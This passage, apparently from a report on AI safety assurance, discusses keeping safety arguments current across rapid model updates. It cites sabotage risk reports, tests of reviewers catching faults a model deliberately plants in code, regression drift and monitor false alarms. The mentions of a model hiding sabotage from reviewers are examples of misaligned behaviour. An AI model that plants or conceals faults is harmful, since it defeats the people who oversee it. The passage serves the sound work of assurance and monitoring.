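Developers of frontier AI models release new versions every few months, so they have good reason to reuse their safety arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and the following February it published a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both reports conclude that the risk is very low but not negligible, based on evidence that the model has no dangerous hidden goals and on safeguards that limit the harm it could do. Much of the argument's structure therefore carried over, though the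 newer model needed its own tests.

Evidence about safeguards can also become outdated even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose reviewers catch 95 per cent of the faults that one model deliberately puts into code. A more capable successor may hide faults better, so the developer has to repeat the test with the new model.

Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for systems that keep changing. It combines claims about the new version with comparisons to the previous one, controls for updating and rolling back, and indicators that raise an alert. Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions. A risk report in this form would let readers see which claims the developer had retested and which it had carried over.

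But comparing a new version with the old one can miss a loss of safety. If both models fail 5 of 1,000 safety tests, the new model's true failure rate could still be about twice the old one's. Small losses can also accumulate. If a developer accepts each version as long as its failure rate is no more than 5 per cent higher than the last one's, ten updates can raise the rate by 63 per cent. Developers can prevent this by also comparing every version with a fixed baseline, as Denney and Pai do with the approved level of risk.

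### Fast updates and slow reviews

If a developer updates a system every week and an independent review takes three weeks, the reviewers will always be approving a version that users no longer have. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agents, warns that AI-driven changes to code, prompts and tools may come too fast for people to maintain assurance cases by hand. It adds that these agents may help produce the material that reviewers have to assess. If an agent writes a change, its tests and the revised argument, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

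Software that updates the argument automatically can rerun a proof within minutes, and it won't miss a correctly linked claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* suggests automating the low-impact claims and leaving the high-stakes ones to people. But somebody has to decide which claims are low-impact, and the sensor on the tall mast shows how easily a routine replacement can affect something important.

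The methods also differ in what happens after a violation. Under Assurance 2.0, a challenged claim stays unsupported until someone investigates, but under the subjective-logic rule, confidence can recover by itself. A cone detector could fail on one kind of cone, process sixty easy frames after the vehicle drives past it, and return to its old score although nobody has found the cause. Herd and Heinemann suggest setting thresholds that trigger human action and keeping records for auditors, but the score doesn't depend on an investigation.

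A sensible compromise is to let software lower confidence or withdraw a claim immediately, but require a person to restore either. The drawback is that people must investigate the monitors' false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 operating hours, a fleet of 100 robots that each run for 20 hours a day produces two a day. If each takes half a day to investigate, they occupy one engineer full time. The operator may be tempted to loosen the threshold or clear alarms without reading them, which would be another case of practical drift.

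While a review is under way, the operator can restrict the system or return to the last approved version. But the surroundings may have changed since that version was approved. If warehouse workers now wear hooded coats, for example, the earlier approval may no longer apply either, and the robots may have to stay out of the aisles until the review is finished.
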